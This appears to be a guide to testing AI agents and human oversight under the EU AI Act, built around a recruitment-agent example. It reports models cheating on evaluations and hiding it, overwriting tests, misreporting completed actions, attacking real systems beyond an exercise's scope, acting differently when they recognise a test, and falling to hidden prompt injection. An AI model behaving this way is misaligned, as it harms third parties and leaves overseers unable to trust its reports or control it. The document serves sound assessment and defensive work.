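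One of the agents succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded five times in a row on about 0.5% of them. It did so on 15.5%, because some tasks were easy for it and others nearly impossible. An employer would also want to know whether the recruitment agent's failures are concentrated on certain vacancies. An agent that handles 90% of vacancies perfectly and always fails on the rest is easier to manage than one that fails on any vacancy one time in ten, provided someone knows which vacancies the first agent can't handle.

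Rabanser and colleagues wanted to know whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general research questions and 26 customer service cases from τ-bench, with five runs of each. They used twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency between runs
- robustness to faults and rewording
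- predictability, meaning whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success
- safety, meaning how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does

Their measure of consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The measure is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed. If a good candidate makes the shortlist in seven runs out of ten, as in the earlier example, the agent's consistency for that candidate is only 0.16.

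Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, much less than accuracy did. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely at all on the research questions. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models did predict their own chances of success more accurately and break fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

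The study covers two sets of tasks and one version of the surrounding software for each, so a specialised agent might do better or worse. The researchers also left out 24 of the 50 airline cases in τ-bench because others had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key, and the agents' accuracy rose considerably as a result. The recruitment company should expect mistakes in its own tests and have someone check the cases where the agent and the panel disagree most.

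Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they deploy an agent, and that these minimums rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks everything it does, but would be unacceptable working unsupervised. A recruiter sees the recruitment agent's shortlist before it takes effect, but nobody sees its rejections, which justifies a much stricter limit for its messages than for its ranking.

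### Testing against attackers

Two public competitions give an idea of how well agents resist hostile instructions. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted both, with support from AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a test held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as a document or web page, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation. An agent that reads documents from 400 strangers is exposed to the more successful kind of attack. More capable models were not consistently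 harder to attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that concentrated on hidden attacks. An attack generally counted only if it worked and the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

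The rates from the two competitions are not comparable, because the rules differed, and newer models may be more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues consider their results an upper limit for attacks in a single exchange, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to trigger, whereas a job applicant would have to guess.

Still, a low success rate per attempt can add up. If four candidates for each vacancy try to manipulate the agent, an employer that fills 50 vacancies a year will face 200 attempts. At a success rate of 0.5%, one attempt a year will work on average. The rate could rise quickly if candidates share a method that works.

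An upper bound like the one for messages and bookings would be misleading here, because it describes how often something happens under typical conditions, and an attacker can repeat whatever worked last time. The company should instead report how many testers it used, how long they worked, what they knew about the agent, how many attempts they made and which succeeded. An assessor learns more from ten skilled testers failing to find a working attack in two weeks than from 10,000 repetitions of an old attack.

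Automatic attacks are cheaper, and they are useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned. But Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed sets of attacks soon go out of date, and that newer attacks have beaten defences that had stopped every attack in a test.

### Recording and reporting the results

For every run, the company should record the agent and model versions, the instructions, the scenario, each tool call and its response, the final state of the mailbox and calendars, and the grade. Storing these records costs little compared with running the agent. If the applications are real, the company also has to protect the personal data in the logs.

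The agent's own account cannot replace full logs. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes told a customer it would do something, got the customer's agreement and then never did it. If the recruitment agent did this, a candidate could expect an interview that is not in anyone's calendar. The logs are too long for a person to read in full, so the company needs programs to search them for forbidden steps.

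The report should then give the result with its uncertainty. For the claim about messages and bookings, it could read: "We ran version 3.3 once on each of 300 different simulated vacancies. All runs finished, and none contained a failure as defined in the test plan. For vacancies like those in the test, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%."

When each task is run several times, the calculation has to keep those runs together. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does this by resampling. For the shortlist test, the company would draw ten vacancies at random from its ten, allowing repeats, and calculate the average using all the runs of each vacancy drawn. Over thousands of repetitions, the spread of the averages shows how much the result depends on which vacancies happened to be in the test. Ten vacancies is a small number for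 this method, which is another reason to test more.

### Where can the tests take place?

Most of these tests need a **simulated environment**, like the one for messages and bookings, where the agent can run thousands of times and its failures harm nobody. But a simulation can be wrong. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer in τ-bench sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action. In some cases, the benchmark counted this as a success.

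A **regulatory sandbox** is a controlled environment in which a company can develop and test an innovative system for a limited time before selling it, under a plan agreed with the authority. Article 57, as amended, requires each member state to have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. The rules for hiring systems apply four months later, so a company that waits for a new sandbox will have little time to use the results.

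If a system processes personal data, the data protection authority also takes part in the sandbox. This could help the recruitment company find out whether it may use old job applications. The AI Office can also set up a sandbox at EU level, mainly for agents whose provider belongs to the same group as the maker of the model. The recruitment company rents its model from another firm, so it would need a national sandbox.

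Article 60 lets a provider run tests in **real conditions** outside a sandbox at any time before the sale, alone or with future customers, but the provider needs a test plan. The original Act allowed this only for the listed uses, such as hiring. The 2026 amendment extends it to AI in many regulated products, including medical devices, so the provider of the drug-pump agent could run such tests too, as long as it also follows other laws on them. For products that remain mostly under their own sector's rules, such as cars and aircraft, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission.

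When the agent is tested in real conditions, a wrong rejection affects a real applicant. The recruitment company could reduce this risk by running the agent in the background and withholding its messages while recruiters fill the vacancy as usual. The test would then use real applications and calendars without affecting anyone's chances, but it would not show how candidates and managers respond to the agent's messages.

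The number of runs would also be small. If six employers each fill 50 vacancies a year and take part for two months, the test covers about 50 vacancies. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.8%, far above the company's limit of 1%. Testing in real conditions is more useful for finding situations that nobody thought to simulate, which the company can then add to its scenarios and run hundreds of times.

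## Checking whether test results will hold in use

Suppose the recruitment agent handles 300 simulated vacancies without an error. That result supports a conclusion about how it will handle real vacancies only if the simulated ones resemble them in every way that affects the agent's behaviour. The test might measure the wrong thing, or the simulated environment might differ from the real one. The model might also recognise the test and behave differently, or the employer might give the agent a tool it was never tested with.

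### Does a pass mean that the agent did the job?

Some of the best-known tests of agents have counted failures as successes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing agents. Seven had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. Scoring was flawed in seven of the ten, so a positive result did not reliably mean the agent had completed the task. The errors changed agents' measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

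In τ-bench, the set of customer service tasks, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The benchmark counted such a task as a success if the booking data stayed unchanged, so a program that did nothing scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the files that contained the tests and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

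Errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate a computer, used live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

An assessor can run a do-nothing program with very little effort. The recruitment company's claim about messages and bookings only limits the number of errors, and a program that sent no messages and booked no interviews would make none. If it reported each vacancy as finished, it would pass all 300. The company should also require that every candidate gets the right message and that everyone on the shortlist gets an interview.

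Another easy check is to run the tests on a program that picks candidates at random. It would pass the equal treatment test but fail the shortlist test, because it would find only one of the panel's 20 candidates on average.

The assessor should also find out whether the agent could have looked up the answers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute study cheated on security tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a public benchmark and decrypted its answers.

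The recruitment company tests shortlists on past vacancies. If it copies the managers' old calendars into the test, the agent can use its calendar tool to look up whom the employer interviewed. Those entries would not exist when the agent handled a new vacancy. An assessor could ask for everything the agent can open during the test, apart from the applications, and search it for the names on the panel's list.

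### When the test environment differs from the real one

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model had to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left access open.

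In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository from which programmers install Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In another incident, a different model found a real company with almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.

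Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. The September assessment put more of the blame on the models. It concluded that they had disregarded or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous.

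Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The company's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. None of its security exercises had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When researchers built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of their runs. These rates may not hold in real use either, because the exercise was a simulation, the program running it tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in practice.

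Much smaller differences can also distort a result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release, then checked the predictions against real use.

Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use. The worst was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was that the test software did not match the real product. Without that mismatch, the largest error for any type of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

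An assessor can therefore start by testing the test environment. At the recruitment company, the assessor could try to send a message from the simulated mail server to an outside address. If it arrives, a test of the agent could send real rejections to strangers whose addresses happen to match those of invented candidates.

The assessor can then compare records from the simulation with records from real vacancies, for example from a trial in which the agent runs in the background. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison for coding agents by showing a model two records, one real and one with simulated tools, and asking which was real. At first the model mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could draw on the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, and past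 responses from the same tools.

### Can the agent recognise a test?

Researchers measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it records of tests and of real use and asking which is which. The usual score is the chance that the model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work. Li and colleagues tested 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

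Models can spot common tests even more easily. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a model classified 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

All these figures come from asking the model directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question while it is working, and if it does, it may not act any differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

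- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues from 2025, in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap measures how much a model's willingness to go along with requests depends on whether it seems to be under observation.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions.
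- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A recent model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. The author tested this in a single artificial environment and calls the work very tentative.

The security incidents suggest that recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, every run with a severely harmful action included reasoning that the situation was fake in some way. A model that recognises a test can therefore behave better or worse than it would in real use, and the size of the effect seems to vary between models.

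*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. But the number of such remarks does not show how inaccurate the results are. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the documentation for one of Anthropic's newest models on this point. Awareness of being tested appeared to have shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit records, but the documentation gives little indication of how much those choices changed or in which direction.

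An assessor can estimate how much signs of a test affect the agent's behaviour by running the same scenarios with and without them. For the recruitment agent, these signs might include email addresses ending in "example.com", 400 applications arriving in the same minute, and calendars with no past appointments. If the agent makes more errors without these signs, the original test understated its error rate.

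The company could also add a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that the test checks for equal treatment of men and women. If a measured difference in treatment then disappears, the agent's fairness depends on a prompt it won't get in real use. If nothing changes, the evidence is weaker, because the agent may have recognised the test even without the added sentence.

### What the employer adds

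The recruitment company tests its agent with the tools and instructions it supplies, but employers will want to adapt them. One employer might connect a tool that searches social media, which could reveal a candidate's religion or pregnancy. Another might upload ten years of hiring decisions as examples, including any that were influenced by prejudice. A third might add the instruction "prefer people who can start immediately", which would count against anyone with a long notice period.

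A few words can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Anthropic replayed key moments from the incident in which its model mistook a real company for the fictional target. The model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. When researchers added a notice to the company's system stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read data. A stronger note in the model's instructions reduced the rate to zero. These additions made the agent safer, but an employer's additions could make it less safe.

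Wider access can matter too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

Testing every possible set-up would be too expensive. If the company offered eight optional tools, employers could combine them in 256 ways. Testing each combination on 300 vacancies at €8 per run would cost more than €600,000. Employers' own instructions would add many more variations. Williams and colleagues warn that their predictions may not hold when a model gets significantly different tools.

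The company can reduce the problem by offering fewer options, testing the riskiest combinations and blocking untested tools. An assessor can check the block by opening an employer's account and trying to connect an untested tool. After the first sales, the assessor could compare customers' set-ups with those in the test report.

### The case for process evidence

If tests cannot cover the situations an agent will meet, an assessor can still learn a lot from how its makers designed, limited and monitored it. Some of this information may be impossible to get from any affordable test.

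Anthropic, for example, trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. The version trained without the exercises did slightly worse in safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, so the company released it.

Anthropic now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake, which probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The test scores alone would have given an assessor little reason to worry, but an assessor who also knew about the training could have asked how the model behaved when a task was impossible, as in the incidents.

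Limits on an agent's access can also work in situations nobody foresaw and prevent failures too rare for tests to find. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

However, "no internet access" was itself a statement about design, and it was false. Someone had to check whether the environment could reach the internet, because rereading the instructions would not have shown this.

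The same applies to monitoring. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated it as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. An assessor could not have learned this from a description of the monitor.

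Even the lesson about training came from observation. When Anthropic chose between the two versions, it had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and very little evidence that they helped. It became reasonably confident of their value only after further experiments, including one in which a version trained with more of them showed less biased reasoning. Process evidence is therefore most useful for deciding what to test and for adding limits that are easier to test than the whole agent.

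### Combining both kinds of evidence in one argument

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways often set out their evidence in a **safety case**, a structured argument that breaks one claim into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. Li and colleagues argue that a safety case for an AI system has to allow for the possibility that the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested.

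The recruitment company could write one for the claim that no candidate gets a rejection before a recruiter has approved the shortlist.

| What has to be true | Documentary evidence | Behavioural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The email tool blocks rejections until approval | Design and source code of the block | Testers use the tool directly to attempt 1,000 rejections without approval, under varied conditions |
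| The agent cannot reject anyone in another way | List of the six tools and their permissions | Testers tell the agent to reject a candidate through a calendar invitation |
| Only a recruiter can record an approval | Access rights | Testers hide fake approvals in applications |
| The block works at every employer | Record of each installation | The software attempts a test rejection before the agent starts work |
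| Someone notices if the block fails | Monitoring plan | Testers plant an early rejection and time the alarm |

The second row shows why the company needs both columns. The documents might describe the email block accurately, but the agent also books meetings, and an invitation can contain text. If testers got the agent to send a rejection in an invitation, the company could restrict invitations to fixed wording and test again.

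Testing the block directly also avoids the problem of recognition, because a model cannot recognise a test in which it takes no part.

Combining the two kinds of evidence can support a much stronger claim than the company could afford to prove only by running the agent. Suppose the agent never tries to send an early rejection in 300 different simulated vacancies, and the email tool blocks all 1,000 direct attempts. By the calculation used for earlier tests, the agent tries to send an early rejection in at most about 1% of vacancies, and the block fails in at most about 0.3% of attempts. If the two failures are independent, an early rejection gets through in at most about 0.003% of vacancies, or one in 33,000. To show this only by running the agent, the company would need about 100,000 runs without a failure, which would cost €800,000.

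The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the agent and the block fail independently. If a software fault wrongly marks a shortlist as approved, the agent will send the rejections and the block will let them through. The failure rate then depends on how often that fault occurs, so testers should deliberately create the fault and see whether anything else stops the messages. The 1% figure also depends on how well the simulated vacancies match real ones.

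Because the company writes the argument itself, it may leave out a way for the claim to fail. An assessor should therefore look for missing rows as well as check the evidence in the existing ones. For example, the table does not cover a recruiter who approves the shortlist for the wrong vacancy.

A safety case can give less support to the shortlist claim. The company can program a block on early rejections, but it has no simple rule for recognising a poor shortlist. For that, the company would have to rely mainly on its tests and on the recruiter who approves the list.

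## Testing whether human oversight works

The recruiter who approves the shortlist is the last person who can stop the agent from rejecting a good candidate. Approving the shortlist takes one click, and the click looks the same whether the recruiter has read every application or none.

### What Article 14 requires

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These risks include those from foreseeable misuse, so the recruitment company has to plan for recruiters who approve a shortlist without opening it.

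The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the company could build the approval step into the system and specify that employers must give recruiters an hour a day for reviewing. Article 13, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, requires the instructions for use to describe these measures.

The system must enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

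- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The article doesn't define levels, so the provider has to judge what is enough. An agent that sends rejections itself needs closer oversight than one that only suggests which applications to read first.

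For systems that identify people at a distance, such as the security agent, Article 14 requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If two guards each miss 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. If the second guard can see the first one's answer, the figure could be much closer to 30%.

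### A button, a trained person and a caught error

A technical file can fail to distinguish three claims: that a stop or approval control exists, that a trained person is in charge of it, and that this person catches errors in practice.

An assessor can test the control by using it. With the recruitment agent, the assessor could press stop after the agent has sent 100 of 380 rejections, count how many more go out, and check whether the recruiter can see which candidates have already received one. Some agents would do badly, because in five of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues examined, users could not easily intervene between sending a request and the end of the task. Some models have acted to avoid oversight, and Nannini and colleagues also raise this risk for agents, so the control should work without the agent's cooperation.

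Training certificates and staff rotas can show that a trained person is in charge, but finding out how many errors that person catches requires an experiment with people.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test human oversight. An assessor using a checklist might look at whether there is a stop button and whether the overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. In an experiment, researchers would count the errors that overseers found and corrected while monitoring the system for a set time. Running such experiments takes expertise in studying human behaviour, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update.

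Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result and still miss ineffective oversight, because every item can be true of a recruiter who approves everything. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and the European standard on oversight is still unfinished.

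The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes a 2018 crash in the United States in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. On paper, the car had human oversight, because an operator sat in it and could take control. But the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

### Do people correct biased advice?

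Two large experiments have tested how people respond to biased advice about job candidates.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Four candidates, two White and two of another ethnicity, were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias.

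Without recommendations, participants chose White and other candidates at about the same rate. When the AI recommended only one group for well-paid jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. With moderate bias, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor sometimes followed them.

These results may overstate the problem. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not mean choosing a worse one, and nobody was hiring for a real job. Participants also chose the unsuitable candidate in 15% of scenarios, so some may not have been reading carefully. The researchers excluded those scenarios.

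The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied professionals instead. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose performed well.

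The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They had slightly favoured women without AI, but discriminated against women and against Italians when they used the biased AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

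However, even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

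People followed the AI more closely in one experiment than in the other, but biased advice led to biased choices in both. The professionals' results also suggest that warning recruiters about bias does little by itself, so a training record that mentions automation bias is weak evidence of effective oversight. The recruiter in the example has an even harder task because they see only the 20 shortlisted candidates, while participants in both studies could see every candidate.

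### How carefully do people approve an agent's actions?

The best data on approvals come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

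An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. But the gap is large, and an automatic check could help the recruitment company too. The check could not replace the recruiter, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons".

Users seem to look more closely at the plans that the coding agent presents for approval than at its individual requests, rejecting 39% of the plans and 3% of the requests. Rejecting a plan suggests that the user read it, even if they only wanted something different.

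Experienced users manually approve AI agents' actions less often than new users do, but interrupt the agents more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be sensible, but the figures do not measure how many errors users missed.

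Human oversight is difficult partly because agents take so many actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a single instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Time pressure makes oversight harder still. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

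Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at it. They stop paying close attention to what they approve and lose the skills they would need to step in. A recruiter who has not read a full set of applications for a year may no longer notice that a strong one is missing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice at the underlying work.

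### Can a human check make a faulty system look safe?

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that laws often let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them. If people cannot oversee an algorithm as intended, the rule reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without fixing it. Similarly, an employer could answer a complaint about the recruitment agent by pointing out that a recruiter had approved every shortlist.

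The AI Act partly avoids this problem. It requires human oversight in addition to accuracy and risk management, so the company cannot use the recruiter to excuse a poor agent. But under internal control, the company itself decides whether its oversight is effective, and no outsider checks this before the sale. Green's objection therefore still applies if the company never measures which of the agent's errors recruiters catch.

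The legal scholar Melanie Fink analyses Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act. She examines whether overseers have enough authority, understand the system, and work in an environment that lets them do the job, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). A recruiter with the authority to override the agent still cannot oversee it properly if the working environment allows only ten minutes for 400 applications.

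Fink also argues that people are not very good at checking an algorithm's accuracy but can do other things well, such as listening to the people it affects. The employer could let rejected candidates ask a recruiter to look at their application again. The recruiter would then have a specific reason to doubt the agent, though only some of the wrongly rejected candidates would ask.

There is some evidence that better design helps. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) cites an experiment in which more people spotted a biased algorithm when they were given a simple explanation of it. The results of all these studies depend heavily on the task and the people, so the recruitment company cannot use a catch rate from any of them as its own.

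### Planting errors

The company can plant errors to measure how often its own recruiters catch them. It first has to change the approval screen so that it also lists the candidates the agent proposes to reject, because a recruiter who sees only the shortlist cannot tell who is missing.

A large employer might receive 400 applications a day for three vacancies and use an agent to screen them. The agent shortlists 20 people for each vacancy and proposes to reject the other 340. If it misses four of the 20 best candidates for each vacancy, it wrongly proposes to reject 12 people a day, or 3% of applicants.

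Five recruiters each spend one day reviewing 340 proposed rejections. The applications are old, and a panel has already agreed on them. The company hides 12 strong candidates in each recruiter's list, 60 in total, so that errors are about as common as in real work. If half the list were wrong, the recruiters would soon become suspicious. They know that the company is studying their work but not what it is counting. The mail server holds back every message.

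*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test, in which reviewers get harmless but wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long each approval takes and how often reviewers change or reject a proposal. If reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest and would need stronger oversight under Article 14.

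Suppose the recruiters catch 42 of the 60 errors, or 70%. The 95% interval is about 58% to 80%. The number of wrong rejections that remain each day is

400 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.70) = 3.6

Using the ends of the interval would give a result between about 2.4 and 5. If the recruiters were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the result would be 10.4.

The interval assumes that the 60 errors are independent, but they may not be. If the five recruiters caught 12, 12, 8, 6 and 4 errors, the average would still be 70%, but a candidate's chance of having an error caught would depend on which recruiter was working that day. An interval that allows for these differences runs from about 33% to 100%. To narrow it, the company would need to test more recruiters rather than give each one more errors, as with the test vacancies.

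The test also has to count correct rejections that the recruiters overturn, because a recruiter who overturned everything would catch all 60 errors. Unnecessary overrides can do harm. Walter cites a study of American judges which found that they would have sent considerably fewer people to prison, without making the public less safe, if they had followed an algorithm's recommendations.

### Workload and order

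The rate could decline during the day and still average 70%. Each recruiter works for four hours and reviews 85 rejections an hour, or one every 42 seconds. Over the five days, 15 planted errors come up in each hour of the shift.

| Hour of the shift | Errors caught, out of 15 | Wrong rejections left per day if the whole list got this level of attention |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 1.6 |
| Second | 12 | 2.4 |
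| Third | 10 | 4.0 |
| Fourth | 7 | 6.4 |

These rates are rough because each hour had only 15 errors. If the decline is real, the employer could reduce wrong rejections from 3.6 to about 1.6 a day by having four recruiters review for one hour each, with no change in total working time.

The order of the list matters too. Suppose the employer can spare only one hour in total, enough to review a quarter of the list. In random order, about three of the 12 wrong rejections will come up, and the recruiter will catch 2.6 of them, leaving 9.4. If the list starts with the candidates closest to the cut-off, and nine of the 12 are among the first 85, the recruiter will catch 7.8, leaving 4.2. The gain may be smaller, because close cases are harder to judge.

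Recruiters could also assess a few applications before they see the agent's ranking. Mitchell and colleagues cite anchoring research that found people agree with an AI more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. The company could run the planted-error test with and without this step and compare the results.

### Review before, during and after an action

The best time for human review depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action. Even a recruiter who catches every error can't help if the rejection has already been sent.

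| Time of review | Suitable for | Recruitment agent | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Irreversible actions | Rejections | Share of planted errors caught |
| During | Long tasks in which harm builds up slowly | Booking interviews over several days | Time until someone notices and takes over |
| After | Reversible actions, and patterns across many cases | Rankings, shortlisting rates for men and women | Share of errors found and corrected in time |

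*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule that irreversible actions, such as sending emails or deleting files, always need approval and reversible ones generally do not. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends confirmation before an irreversible step, along with a preview of the agent's plan and a way to pause the agent or take over from it.

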